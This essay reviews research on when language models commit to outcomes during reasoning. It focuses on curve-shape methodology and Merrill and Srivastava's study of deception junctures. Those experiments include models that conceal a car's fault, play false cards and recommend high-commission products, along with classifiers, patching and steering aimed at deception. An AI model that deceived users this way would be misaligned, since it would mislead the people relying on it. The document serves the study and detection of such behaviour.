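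Token-level curves can change sharply at a single token or over several. The Mia Sara collapse in Bigelow and colleagues' 2024 study happened at one token, but in two of their algebra examples the sharp change took a few tokens. Some decisive tokens look irrelevant. In a word problem about electricity use, the most common final answer is $3,528 if the model opens a parenthesis after "weekly consumption", and $504 if it writes "by" instead. Other decisive tokens are mistakes. In an example from Ko and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a second 7 instead of a 3 when factoring 1,092, and most continuations after that digit were wrong.

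*Forking Fast* also resampled two questions with 1,000 continuations for each likely next token, which left little noise in the curves. They were flat or drifted slowly almost everywhere and changed abruptly at a few points, sometimes at a single token. This supports the idea of rare, sharp forks, though only for short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model.

Ko and colleagues counted such points over 1,610 traces. They call a token a cliff if the estimated probability of a correct answer falls there by more than

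$$0.1 + 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. They found 709 cliffs in 358 traces, and 47.2% of those traces had more than one. Replacing 0.1 with 0.2, which means a drop of roughly 0.29 to 0.34, leaves 202 cliffs, or one for every eight traces. With 0.4 there are 80.

Many of the 709 cliffs are probably noise. The paper calls a cliff deterministic if the model had more than a 99% chance of writing the token where it occurs. If the continuations used settings close to those behind the 99% figure, such a token can't move the true curve by more than 0.01, yet each of these cliffs is a measured drop of at least 0.18. By the paper's percentages, about 29% of the cliffs are deterministic. Around 70% of all tokens in the traces are equally predictable, so if false cliffs are spread evenly over the text, about 40% of the 709 (29/70) are false. The paper reports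 that larger models have a higher proportion of deterministic cliffs and interprets this as a change in how the models fail, but it may only mean that larger models have fewer real cliffs.

The paper's resampling test shows that many of the other cliffs are real. For Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to school-level maths problems, the researchers drew new continuations on both sides of the first cliff. The average share of correct answers was 0.60 before the token and 0.23 after it. These continuations weren't used to find the cliffs, so the search didn't inflate the average drop of 0.37.

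An informal experiment with a Qwen3 reasoning model, using 20 continuations per token, found a similar mixture in three hand-picked traces. In one, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 30% to 80% as the model stated an anatomical fact, starting with a word it had only a 14% chance of choosing. In another, the chance rose in stages as the model recalled a study and then its findings. In the third, it rose from about 30% to 80–100% when the model named "Option H", apparently as a guess.

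We don't yet know whether the shift toward deception happens at a single token or builds up over a sentence. Merrill and Srivastava point out that their method locates a sentence boundary, not a single causal token. Resampling inside the junctures would settle the question. A 14-word sentence has perhaps 18 tokens, so 50 continuations after each would come to 900, more than the 730 or so that the corpus uses for a whole trace. Repeatedly halving the sentence would require testing only four or five positions, or about 250 continuations, but could miss shifts in probability that cancel out.

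Looking for tokens where the model was uncertain is unreliable, though it would take even less compute. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that this method often flags places where the likely tokens mean the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". Determining whether the choice of token affects the outcome requires sampling continuations.

### What counts as deception

A curve for "deceptive" is the sum of the curves for every form of deception that the label covers, so its steps are the sums of their steps. Steps in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the car seller has a 45% chance of denying the fault outright and a 15% chance of dodging the question. A sentence that shifts these to 10% and 50% changes the model's plan substantially, but the curve stays at 0.60. Steps in the same direction add up. If a sentence raises the chance of each form from 10% to 30%, the curve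 jumps from 0.20 to 0.60 and passes the 0.3 threshold, although neither form does so alone.

All five of Merrill and Srivastava's settings use yes/no labels that merge different outcomes.

| Setting | Counts as deceptive | Some differences the label hides |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | playing at least one card of the wrong rank | one false card or several |
| Maze guide | recommending any direction off the shortest paths | which wrong direction, and whether by mistake |
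| Investment adviser | recommending the product that is worst for the client and pays the highest commission | whether the accompanying message is candid |
| Used-car seller | choosing the action "conceal issue" | a lie, an omission or an evasive answer |
| Job candidate | choosing to claim a higher offer | how large the invented offer is |

In Bluff, a play is labeled deceptive if it includes at least one false card, however many there are. If a model was going to play two correct cards and adds a false one, the label changes from honest to deceptive, but it doesn't change if the model goes from one false card to four.

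Cut-offs like this can turn small shifts into large jumps. Suppose a grader scores each finished reply from 0 to 10 for how misleading it is, and the scores from any one prefix follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a sentence raises the average from 4.7 to 5.3 and the label "deceptive" starts at 5, the share of deceptive replies jumps from 27% to 73%. If the label starts at 7, the share stays near zero. One could plot the average score instead. It is also an expectation over finished traces, so it has the same martingale property as a probability.

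All wrong moves in the maze get the same label, and they are equally harmful. Each move on a grid changes the distance to the exit by one, so every wrong move adds two moves to the explorer's route. Honest mistakes also count as deceptive, though they may be uncommon because the guide's prompt lists the shortest directions. Still, if a model loses track of that list halfway through its reasoning, the "deception" curve could jump without any intention to mislead.

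The labels for the seller and the adviser depend on the action the model selects, not on what it writes to the customer. An adviser who recommends the worst product counts as deceptive even if it openly explains the drawbacks, and one who recommends a better product counts as honest even if its sales pitch is misleading. A jump in either curve is therefore a jump in the probability of an action, and the message could become misleading earlier, later or not at all.

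The treatment of unfinished traces can also change the curve's shape. *Forking Fast* also resampled a distilled reasoning model at sentence boundaries, limiting continuations to 1,536 tokens and labeling those without a usable answer "other". In one example, the abrupt change came where continuations stopped reaching an answer. A jump like this may reflect the length limit more than any change in what the model would have answered.

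### Distance from the starting point

Keeping more outcomes helps only if the analysis doesn't merge them again. Bigelow and colleagues' 2024 study used only the distance from the start because few tools can find change points in several curves at once. The following example uses the same Euclidean distance with three outcomes for the car seller.

| Prefix | Honest | Lie | Evasion | Distance from start | Distance from previous prefix |
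|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | |
| Sentence 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The second sentence changes the distribution as much as the first, replacing the lie with an evasion. The distance from the starting distribution doesn't show this change. Neither does a yes/no label for deception, which has a probability of 0.80 after each sentence.

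Measuring distance from the start can also create a break that isn't in the probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the probability of one starts at 0.5, falls to 0.3 and then rises in steps of 0.1 to 0.7. During the rise, the distance from the start is 0.28, 0.14, 0, 0.14 and 0.28. These distances form a V, so a model that fits straight lines needs a change point at the bottom, where the probability passes back through 0.5.

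*Forking Fast* avoids both problems by fitting its change-point model to the counts of all the answers and defining a fork by the distance between neighbouring distributions. This distance is never negative, and sampling noise adds to it. With 200 continuations, two independent estimates of the same distribution differed by about 0.045 on average, so small distances between neighbours are weak evidence of a real change.

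Bogdan and colleagues also measure the KL divergence between the distributions of answers before and after a sentence. Their main measure compares the answers after the sentence with those after alternatives that have a different meaning. This can make a sentence look much more important than its step in the curve does. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of writing a sentence after which it lies 80% of the time, and otherwise lies 20% of the time. The sentence raises the curve only from 0.74 to 0.80, but the probability of lying is 0.60 higher after it than after the alternatives.

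### Checking whether a jump depends on these choices

The most direct check is to refine the grid. If the true curve is smooth, halving the unit of text roughly halves the largest step, which would fall from 0.23 to 0.12 in the log-odds example, but a fork at a single token keeps its full size on any grid. A finer grid also has more boundaries, so it needs more continuations per cut to keep false jumps rare.

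A researcher who has measured outcome probabilities after every sentence can vary the segmentation by dropping every second prefix, first the odd ones and then the even ones, and counting the junctures again. This needs no extra sampling. Cutting the text every 20 tokens instead of at full stops does need extra sampling, but it would show whether two models differ in how they reason or only in how they punctuate.

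Relabelling also takes little compute, because it reuses the original continuations. A program could plot a separate curve for each direction in the maze guide, and for each number of false cards in Bluff. A second model would have to sort the car seller's messages into lies, omissions and evasions, and it would make some errors.

The same data can be plotted on both scales. Before the last sentence, Trace B's steps are between 0.10 and 0.13 in probability and between 0.4 and 0.9 in log-odds, so it looks gradual on both. The fifth sentence of Trace A raises the log-odds by 3.1, while no other sentence before the last changes them by more than 0.8. So the jump in Trace A isn't just a steady rise in log-odds passing through the middle of the probability scale.

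## Why do some studies find a sharp commitment and others a gradual one?

Two 2026 studies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same temperature, 0.7, and cuts at similar distances, but found curves of different shapes. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* finds that confidence in the answer typically jumps at one sentence, while *The belief-action gap in language model agents* finds that an agent's preference for its next move settles gradually.

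Neither study measured a resampled curve. Both measured forced-answer curves, which can look very different.

### Two descriptions of gpt-oss-20b

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* used competition maths (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). After every sentence of a trace, the researchers ended the reasoning, added "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's confidence in the answer that came next. On MATH-500, the confidence clustered near its starting and final levels. Across 3,119 MATH-500 traces, the largest change in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest.

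The agent in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid drawn in text. It reasons for a median of 1,480 tokens before each move. The researchers interrupted 1,276 of these decisions at up to 80 points each, usually 20 tokens apart, and recorded the probabilities of left, right, up and down. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 to 0.92, and the leading move changed an average of 6.0 times per decision before it settled. The paper calls this gradual and cites work by Gai and colleagues (2026) on premature confidence in reasoning as consistent with it.

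These probabilities come directly from the model's logits, so they don't have the sampling error found in curves built from 50 continuations. That error therefore does not explain the disagreement.

### Forced answers and free continuations

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and usually gets such questions right when it can write out the steps. The numbers below are invented.

| Latest sentence | Right answer if the model continues freely | Right answer if forced now |
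|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| "24 is 20 plus 4." | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| "17 × 20 = 340." | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| "17 × 4 = 68." | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| "340 + 68 = 408." | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The forced-answer curve jumps by 0.55 at "17 × 4 = 68" because that step leaves the model less work to do before answering. The resampled curve barely moves because the model was going to write that sentence anyway, so writing it didn't change the outcome.

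The free-continuation curve can also shift sharply while the forced-answer curve stays flat. If the model had opened with "17 is about 20, so I'll just estimate", the probability of a right answer after free continuation might have dropped from 0.97 to 0.05. The forced-answer curve would have stayed near 0.10, because the model couldn't yet have given the right answer on either plan.

Bogdan and colleagues found this contrast in real maths traces. They made the model answer 100 times after each sentence and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. Calculations ranked as the most important sentences by that measure. Their main measure, which uses free continuations, instead ranked plans and expressions of doubt highest, such as decisions to go back and try again. They explain that a calculation may be essential to the answer and yet follow almost automatically from an earlier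 plan. Forced answers stay wrong until the calculation appears, so the forced-answer measure misses the plan's effect.

An addition experiment in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* shows how much the two curves can differ. Versions of Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, from two stages of training each wrote out their reasoning for 100 problems.

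| | Earlier stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Right when forced to answer with no reasoning | 99% | 98% |
| Right when forced two thirds of the way through | 19% | 17% |
| Right when forced after the complete reasoning | 89% | 95% |
| Original traces that ended correctly | 90% | 97% |

The forced-answer curve is U-shaped, but the average resampled probability can't have fallen with it. Since 90% and 97% of the traces reached the right answer, continuations from the two-thirds mark must have been right about as often, if they used the same sampler. The paper suggests that half-finished sums in the text pull the forced answer towards intermediate quantities. A steep late rise like this one shows when the model can give the answer on demand, but is weak evidence of when the outcome became likely.

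Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection—Extraction Gap*, compared the two methods directly on the 500 problems of MATH-500. They cut each trace at nine points, sampled eight free continuations at each, and also forced an answer. With only the first 10% of the reasoning from Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode, at least six of the eight continuations were right for 70% of the problems, but the forced answer was right for only 34%. For GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of gpt-oss-20b, the corresponding figures were 92.4% and 22.0%. (The abstract puts the failures of forced answers at 42% of the recoverable cases. That seems to be 208 failures out of all 500 problems. Out of the 350 or so recoverable ones, it would be 59%.)

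Two of their examples look much like the multiplication above. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to 99 − 100, the model said 50 when forced to answer, while all eight free continuations reached −50. Asked for the square root of $f(f(f(f(1))))$ with $f(x) = 2^x$, it said 4 when forced, which is only $f(f(1))$, while all eight continuations reached 256.

Wang and Zhu conclude that models know the answer before they can say it. I don't think the comparison supports that, at least not in any strong sense of "know". The same Qwen model solved 82% of the problems in a single run from scratch, so continuations would often succeed even with an empty prefix. Success from the 10% mark shows that the model can solve the problem in the remaining 90%, not that it has already solved it.

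Their results show how much a forced-answer curve depends on the method. Phrases that opened a boxed answer left a gap of 39 to 45 percentage points between free and forced success rates, while other phrases left gaps of 56 to 94 points. The gap also shrank from 54 points at the 10% mark to less than 5 at the 70% mark. Forced answers can therefore improve a lot while the chance of eventual success stays roughly level. The researchers also prove that the gap can't exceed the total variation distance between the free and forced distributions. This bound holds for any two distributions, so it measures the effect of the forcing phrase but doesn't explain it.

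### Does the definition guarantee a jump?

This explains why forced-answer curves can differ from resampled ones, but not why two studies that both force answers disagree. That disagreement could come partly from how *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* chose its traces and defined its boundary.

The researchers dropped traces where the model was already right without reasoning or where its confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5 from start to end. They also dropped traces where a different answer began with the same token as the final one, because the first token couldn't distinguish the two. The ratio of 4.6 is based on the remaining 3,119 traces, fewer than half of the 7,883 that the appendix lists for MATH-500 alone.

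The filter on confidence removes flat curves and guarantees that the remaining curves have room for a jump. The grid-world study has no such filter. For instance, when the agent eventually moved right, that move already had an average probability of 0.66 before any reasoning, so most of those curves couldn't have risen by 0.5. But the filter applies only to the total rise, not to how it is spread across steps, so a curve that climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 in thirty equal steps would pass.

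The definition of the boundary is a more serious problem. The paper places it at the largest upward step, and every curve that rises has one. Finding a boundary in each trace is therefore not evidence that commitment is sharp. Nor is its average position. If a curve consisted of many similar steps in random order, the largest would be equally likely to fall anywhere and would average out at the midpoint. For gpt-oss-20b the average position is between 43% and 68% of the trace, depending on the benchmark, which is about what one would expect from such curves. (For Google's gemma-4-26B it is 13% to 23%, which is too early to arise this way.)

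The ratio of 4.6 between the largest and second-largest steps is better evidence of a sharp shift, because in a curve with dozens of similar steps, the largest would usually be only slightly bigger than the second largest. But a curve can have a high ratio without a large jump. For example, a curve with one step of 0.23 and twelve steps of 0.05 has a ratio of 4.6 and rises by 0.83 in total, yet none of its steps passes the 0.3 threshold for a commitment juncture. Such a curve would have many intermediate values, though, and those were rare on MATH-500. The high ratio and the scarcity of intermediate values are together convincing evidence that many of these maths curves are sharp.

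The paper's definition of confidence is less clear. The main text defines it as the probability of the leading answer, while the appendix treats it as the probability of the first token of the final answer. These differ when a model switches answers. If it goes from 90% confidence in a wrong answer to 90% confidence in the right one, the curve for the leading answer stays flat while the curve for the final answer jumps. Under the first definition, the largest step could even occur when the model reaches a wrong answer that it later abandons.

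### How averaging smooths jumps

The grid-world result has the opposite weakness, because its rise from 0.35 to 0.92 is an average over 1,276 decisions, and an average of sharp curves can be smooth. In the following example, four traces each jump from 0.1 to 0.9 in one step, but at different places.

| Position in the trace | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Trace 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
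| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

No trace ever has a probability of 0.5, but the average passes through it on a straight line from 0.1 to 0.9. In general, if every trace jumps from $a$ to $b$, and $F(t)$ is the share of traces that have jumped by position $t$, the average curve is

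$$\bar p(t) = a + (b-a)\,F(t)$$

The shape of the average curve depends only on where the jumps in the individual traces fall. Four traces that each rose steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 would have the same average.

To avoid this problem, it's safer to measure each trace separately and then average the results, as was done for the ratio of 4.6, than to line up the traces at their largest steps before averaging. Lining them up preserves real jumps, but it also introduces a bias in the other direction. Even if the steps are all small and random, the average will show a bump at the point of alignment, because the analyst put the largest step of every trace there.

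Averaging can't explain everything in the grid-world study, because some of its results describe individual decisions. The leading move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. The probability of the eventual move rose above 0.8 for good at a median of 65%. If a single step had taken each decision from no clear preference to a lasting probability above 0.8, those two points would coincide in every decision, and so would their medians. In many decisions, then, the preference settled first and strengthened later. (That still leaves room for one dominant step at the later point.)

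The 6.0 changes of preference also come from individual decisions, but the count doesn't show how large the steps were. The lead can change when two moves at 0.41 and 0.40 trade places, or when one falls from 0.9 to 0.05. A later experiment in the same study suggests that some of the changes are due to wording. Adding a neutral sentence that named no move to 240 prefixes changed the leading move in 9.6% of cases. In the main data, the leading move changed at about 8% of the cuts (6.0 changes over roughly 77 cuts per decision). The two samples aren't fully comparable, because the 240 prefixes cover high and low confidence equally, but forced preferences evidently change easily.

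Sentences that named a move had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a claim that the second-placed move was correct, that move took the lead in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. The lead might therefore change several times just because an agent mentions its options one at a time as it considers them. We don't know how many of those changes would last if the agent continued freely.

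### Do the tasks explain the difference?

A maths problem normally has one right answer, which becomes available once the last necessary calculation is done, whereas the grid-world agent chooses among four moves, several of which may be equally good. In a subset of 46 decisions, the leading move changed 682 times. Of these changes, 161 went from an optimal move to a suboptimal one, 182 went the other way, and the remaining 339, about half, were between moves of the same quality. An agent that rates going up and going right equally can switch between them without changing its assessment of the situation.

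*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* also contains evidence that the task matters. It counts how many times a trace passes through a confident answer that differs from the final one. On MATH-500, 15% of gpt-oss-20b's traces had two or more such answers, and 59% had none. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, 166 of the 187 traces compared (89%) had at least two. The model and method are the same, so the difference must come from the puzzles or from the longer reasoning they require. The logic puzzles look more like the grid world, where the favoured answer changes several times before it settles. But MATH-500 supplied about four fifths of the model's traces, so a result pooled over all four benchmarks would mostly reflect maths problems.

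Trace length probably contributes too. MATH-500 traces without a confident intermediate answer had a median of 428 tokens, less than a third of the grid-world median. In a longer trace, the same rise in probability can be spread over more sentences, and there are more chances for the curve to change direction.

The two results are largely compatible. The maths study shows that many individual curves are sharp in a sample of mostly maths problems. The grid-world study shows a smooth average, plus some evidence that individual decisions settle in stages. The most useful next step would be to calculate the ratio of the largest step to the second-largest for each of the 1,276 grid-world decisions, with and without a filter for a rise of at least 0.5. The 98,310 forced choices needed for this already exist. A ratio near 4.6 would mean that averaging explains most of the disagreement, while a ratio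 near 1 would mean that the difference in tasks does.

### Early or late commitment

Studies also disagree about when commitment happens, and here the definitions matter even more.

| Study | Task | Definition of commitment | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* | maths, logic, science | largest rise in confidence | 43–68% of the trace for gpt-oss-20b |
| *The belief-action gap in language model agents* | moves on a grid | leading move stops changing | median 49% of the trace |
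| Zhang and colleagues | yes/no questions about sums | eventual answer leads with at least 88% and keeps the lead | 17–31 tokens before the answer |
| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | addition | forced answer is right at every later cut | late in the trace |

For gpt-oss-20b, the sharp and the gradual study agree fairly well on the location, even though they define it differently.

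Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B short questions with a fixed response format that ended in a verdict. When the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, its preference settled about 26 tokens into the response, about 17 tokens before the verdict became readable. When it had to say which of two sums was larger, its preference settled after only about 5 tokens, 31 tokens before the verdict. In eight of these comparisons, the model settled on a wrong answer and then gave it. These results don't show whether the preference shifted sharply or gradually, because a curve has a settling time whether it climbs slowly past 88% or jumps.

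Three of the four definitions require that the answer never changes again, which makes the measured commitment later when a study makes many cuts. Suppose a model has settled on its answer, but each forced reply still has a 2% chance of being wrong because of the wording just before the cut. Over fifty further cuts, about 64% of traces would contain at least one wrong reply, so their commitment would be measured too late. This error is especially likely in addition problems, where partial sums often distort the forced answer.

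Difficulty may also matter. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* reports that Boppana and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could read the answer from a model's internal activations before the text mentioned it, and that the amount of reasoning after the answer became readable depended on task difficulty. The grid-world results are consistent with this if longer reasoning indicates a harder decision. The preference settled at a median of 32% of the trace in the quarter of decisions with the shortest reasoning, and 60% in the quarter with the longest. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* attributes more of the variation to model family than to difficulty.

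### What applies to resampled deception curves

None of these forced-answer experiments involved deception, but the point about averaging is arithmetic, so it applies to any curve. Even if every deceptive trace contained a commitment juncture, the average of the traces could still rise smoothly. Merrill and Srivastava avoid this problem by counting junctures in each trace. The task probably matters for deception too, since the juncture rates they report also vary widely between settings for the same model.

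Step sizes from forced-answer curves don't apply to resampled curves. The martingale property limits how much and how often a resampled curve can move, but forced-answer curves have no such limit, as the U-shape in the addition experiment shows. The ratio of 4.6 therefore can't be used to estimate how often a resampled deception curve jumps.

The claim that reasoning after the boundary is "epiphenomenal", meaning that it no longer affects the answer, doesn't carry over either. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* tested it by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems and then forcing an answer. The answer stayed the same in 72% of runs when half of the numbers after the boundary were changed, compared with 27% when the changes were before it. The later text clearly matters less, but changing it still changed the answer in 28% of runs. The comparison also favours the paper's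 conclusion, because changes after the boundary leave the original derivation intact for the model to copy. If the model instead continued freely from the boundary, it might write something quite different and reach another answer, so a deception curve could be well below 1 at that point.

We don't know whether the two kinds of curve would differ as much for lies as for maths. The car seller knows about the gearbox from the start and doesn't have to calculate anything before concealing it, so one important source of the difference is missing. But a model might be honest when forced to reply at once and deceptive after it has had time to think of an excuse, or it might drop an initial lie on reflection.

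Merrill and Srivastava's settings would be good for testing this because the seller, for example, chooses from a fixed set of actions that includes "conceal issue". A researcher could stop the reasoning after every sentence, force the model to act, and measure the probability of each action, as in the grid-world study. For a trace of 65 sentences, that takes about 65 short evaluations instead of hundreds of full continuations. If a deceptive juncture appeared in the resampled curve but not in the forced-action curve, the sentence at that point would have changed the action the reasoning was likely to lead to, but not yet what the model would do if it had to act immediately.

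## Does a real jump mark a decision by the model?

A jump that passes every statistical check shows that one sentence changed the odds of deception, but not that the model decided anything there, because several different events would produce the same jump.

### Four explanations for one jump

The table returns to the car seller with the faulty gearbox.

| Explanation | How it might look in the car sale | What it predicts |
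|---|---|---|
| Random draw between open options | Honesty and concealment are both still possible, and sampling picks one | The model's internal state before the jump reflects both outcomes and their odds |
| Stated choice | The model writes "I'll tell her the gearbox is fine" | Readers can see the outcome in the sentence, and a rewording with the same meaning has the same effect |
| Change of internal state | After the sentence, the model carries a representation of "conceal" that shapes its reply | Overwriting that representation changes the reply, even if the sentence stays in the text |
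| Accident of wording | The model happens to begin a sentence with "Luckily" and continues with something reassuring | Readers see no choice, and a rewording with the same meaning removes the jump |

These explanations can overlap. Every jump in a sampled trace depends partly on a random draw. The draw may produce a sentence that states a choice, and that sentence may change the internal state. A jump that involved all three would be close to what people ordinarily call a decision, because there were options, one was picked, and later behaviour followed from the pick. An accident of wording is different, because the meaning of the word that caused the jump is unrelated to the outcome.

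The table leaves out the possibility that the model had secretly decided earlier and only announced its decision at the jump. In that case, the curve would have been close to 1 before the sentence, as with Trace A. A hidden decision would still affect the resampled continuations, because a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token) depend only on its weights and the text so far, so continuing from a prefix recreates them, apart from tiny rounding differences.

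Some sentences only announce a choice that is already settled, and these don't produce jumps. When Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B screen job applicants, traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a "no" 99% of the time. The sentence had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. One sentence that did have an effect, "But the question is whether to interview", raised the chance of an interview by up to 7.5 percentage points on average for one résumé. Without stating a choice, it specifies that the decision is only about an interview, so the standards needn't be as high as for hiring.

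### Can readers see the choice?

Merrill and Srivastava asked paid online workers to predict the model's next action from a snippet of its reasoning. All the snippets came from traces that ended in deception. Some stopped just before a commitment juncture, and others included the juncture sentence. Five workers judged each snippet "honest", "deceptive" or "unclear". The paper reports that the share judged deceptive by majority vote rose from 26.1% without the juncture sentence to 78.7% with it, while the unclear share fell from 73.9% to 21.3%.

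The 26.1% is probably the share of "honest" verdicts, mislabelled as "deceptive". The paper's appendix breaks down the individual answers by model, and its percentages fit 250 answers before the juncture, of which 164 were "unclear", 70 "honest" and 16 "deceptive". A majority takes at least three of the five workers, so 16 answers could make at most five snippets "deceptive", or about a tenth of them. The share of individual answers that were "deceptive" rises from about 6% to 63%, so the juncture sentence made an even bigger difference than the headline figures indicate.

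In a second test, workers read a block of reasoning and marked the first sentence where the decision became clear. They found no clear decision in 34.2% of responses. When they chose a sentence, the majority's choice matched the detected juncture 96.8% of the time.

So most of these junctures look like stated choices, and accidents of wording can't explain the majority of them. But the test doesn't include ordinary sentences from the same traces, so we don't know how often workers would see a decision where the curve is flat. Some junctures also remained hard to interpret, and for GPT-OSS-20B, 45% of individual answers were still "unclear" after the juncture sentence.

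### Can a classifier recognise a juncture?

If junctures involve a particular change of internal state, the change might look similar whether the model is bluffing at cards or selling a car. Merrill and Srivastava tested this by training classifiers on four of their five settings and trying them on the fifth. The classifiers had to tell sentence boundaries with a deceptive juncture from other boundaries, using one of three kinds of information:

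- the words and word pairs in the latest sentence or the whole prefix
- the activations in the model's last layer at the end of the prefix
- the model's attention at the same point, meaning how much it draws on the current sentence and how much on earlier ones, and how that has just changed

They scored each classifier by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen juncture a higher score than a randomly chosen boundary of the other kind. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

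| Information used | AUROC in the unseen setting, across the four models |
|---|---|
| Words, better of the two versions | 0.48–0.54 |
| Raw activations | 0.65–0.71 |
| Attention | 0.64–0.73 |
| Attention and compressed activations together | 0.70–0.76 |

The best result, 0.755 for Qwen-7B, means that the classifier ranks a juncture above a boundary that isn't one about three times out of four. That is well above chance but far from a usable alarm, because junctures are rare. If 4% of boundaries are junctures, and the scores for junctures and for other boundaries follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm set to catch half of the junctures would be correct only about one time in nine.

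The classifiers' input also includes the juncture sentence, so they detect a jump that has just happened rather than predict an upcoming one. A sentence like "I'll tell her the gearbox is fine" will leave traces in the activations of any model that understands it, so the results might show only that the models represent the meaning of what they have just written.

The failure of the word-based classifiers doesn't rule this out. Word counts are a crude measure of what a text says, and the words that signal a decision vary with the setting ("commission" for the adviser, "conceal" for the car seller). The human workers could recognise many junctures from the text alone. A stronger baseline would use the activations of a different model given the same text. Position in the trace should also be a baseline, because some of the most useful attention features compare the present value with the highest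 or lowest so far, and the gap between those extremes tends to widen as a trace gets longer.

### What patching changed

Patching tests whether a part of the network affects the model's output. The researcher runs the model on one text, saves the outputs of some components, and inserts them while the model processes another text. Merrill and Srivastava patched attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.

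For each juncture, they kept the text before it fixed and took two possible next sentences, the deceptive one from the trace and an honest one from another continuation. They fed the deceptive sentence to the model token by token, replaced the output of selected heads with their output for the honest sentence, and measured how likely the model now found the deceptive wording. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the score is

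$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \exp\big(\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{original}}\big)$$

They chose the smallest set of heads that cut the likelihood by at least half on a validation sample from the card game Bluff. The results below are for other Bluff examples.

| Model | Heads patched | Reduction with the honest sentence | Reduction with unrelated deceptive sentences | Reduction with random heads |
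|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 of 784 | 57.6% | 32.5% | 10.4% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 of 1,920 | 53.2% | 34.3% | 13.6% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 of 1,024 | 45.5% | 34.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 of 1,536 | 75.4% | 67.1% | 27.9% |

In the other settings, the honest sentence reduced the likelihood by 30.7% to 77.3% with the same heads. Fewer than a tenth of the heads therefore strongly influence whether the model writes the juncture sentence, and their influence isn't limited to card games.

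It is less clear that these heads carry anything like a decision to deceive. Inserting activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated traces also made the juncture sentence much less likely, and for GPT-OSS-20B the effect was nearly as large. Merrill and Srivastava explain that any full replacement disturbs the model because the donor sentences come from different contexts. Their milder intervention, adding an average "deceptive minus honest" direction, reduced the likelihood in Bluff by only 4.4% to 21.1%.

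The missing control is a different deceptive sentence from the same prefix. Activations from the honest sentence contain information about its next words as well as its honesty, so they would make almost any other wording less likely. If activations from a second sentence planning the same lie lowered the original deceptive sentence's likelihood just as much, the heads would be carrying information about the wording rather than the choice to lie.

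The score also makes it easy to overestimate the effect on behaviour. It measures the average reduction per token, so a 50% reduction makes an 18-token sentence about 260,000 times less likely. Even the 34.2% reduction from unrelated deceptive sentences makes it nearly 2,000 times less likely. But the model might still write the same plan in other words. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their patching targets the juncture sentence and not what the model does afterwards.

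To test the internal-state explanation directly, researchers could leave the juncture sentence in the text, patch the heads at that position, and let the model finish freely. If the model lied much less often, the lie would depend on something in the activations that researchers can change without changing the words.

### Brief steering lowered deception only a little

Merrill and Srivastava did measure behaviour in a smaller steering experiment with Qwen-7B. They started from ten prefixes per setting, each ending just before a juncture and already likely to lead to deception. For the first 50 tokens of each continuation, they steered the model by adding a fixed direction to its activations. This direction was the average difference between activations for honest and deceptive sentences in the selected heads. The deception rate fell in every setting, but on average only from 63.0% to 51.9%.

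Fifty tokens is between two and three of Qwen-7B's sentences, enough to cover the point where the juncture sentence would have appeared. If the model could choose deception only at that point, effective steering there should have prevented most of the lies, but it prevented about one in six.

Merrill and Srivastava point out that the model can commit to deception again once the steering stops, and they treat the result as a lower bound on what stronger steering could do. The steering may also have barely changed the first few sentences. Labelling those sentences as honest or deceptive would show which happened. If most were honest and the lies came later, the original juncture was one of several places where the trace could turn towards deception.

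### Jumps at a parenthesis

The best evidence that accidents of wording can cause jumps comes from Bigelow and colleagues. In the electricity problem where the likely answer depended on whether GPT-3.5 wrote an opening parenthesis or "by", both change points they found were at opening parentheses. These parentheses introduced asides that the solution didn't need, such as the unit "(kWh)", so a reader wouldn't recognise them as decisions about the answer. Yet the correct answer, 21, was the most likely at the start and disappeared from the distribution partway through.

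Bigelow and colleagues compare this with human speech. Someone who means to say that a character woke up in a hotel but accidentally says "hole" is unlikely to change the story to fit, but a language model might. They suggest that people usually have some plan before they speak, whereas these models settle what comes next as they write.

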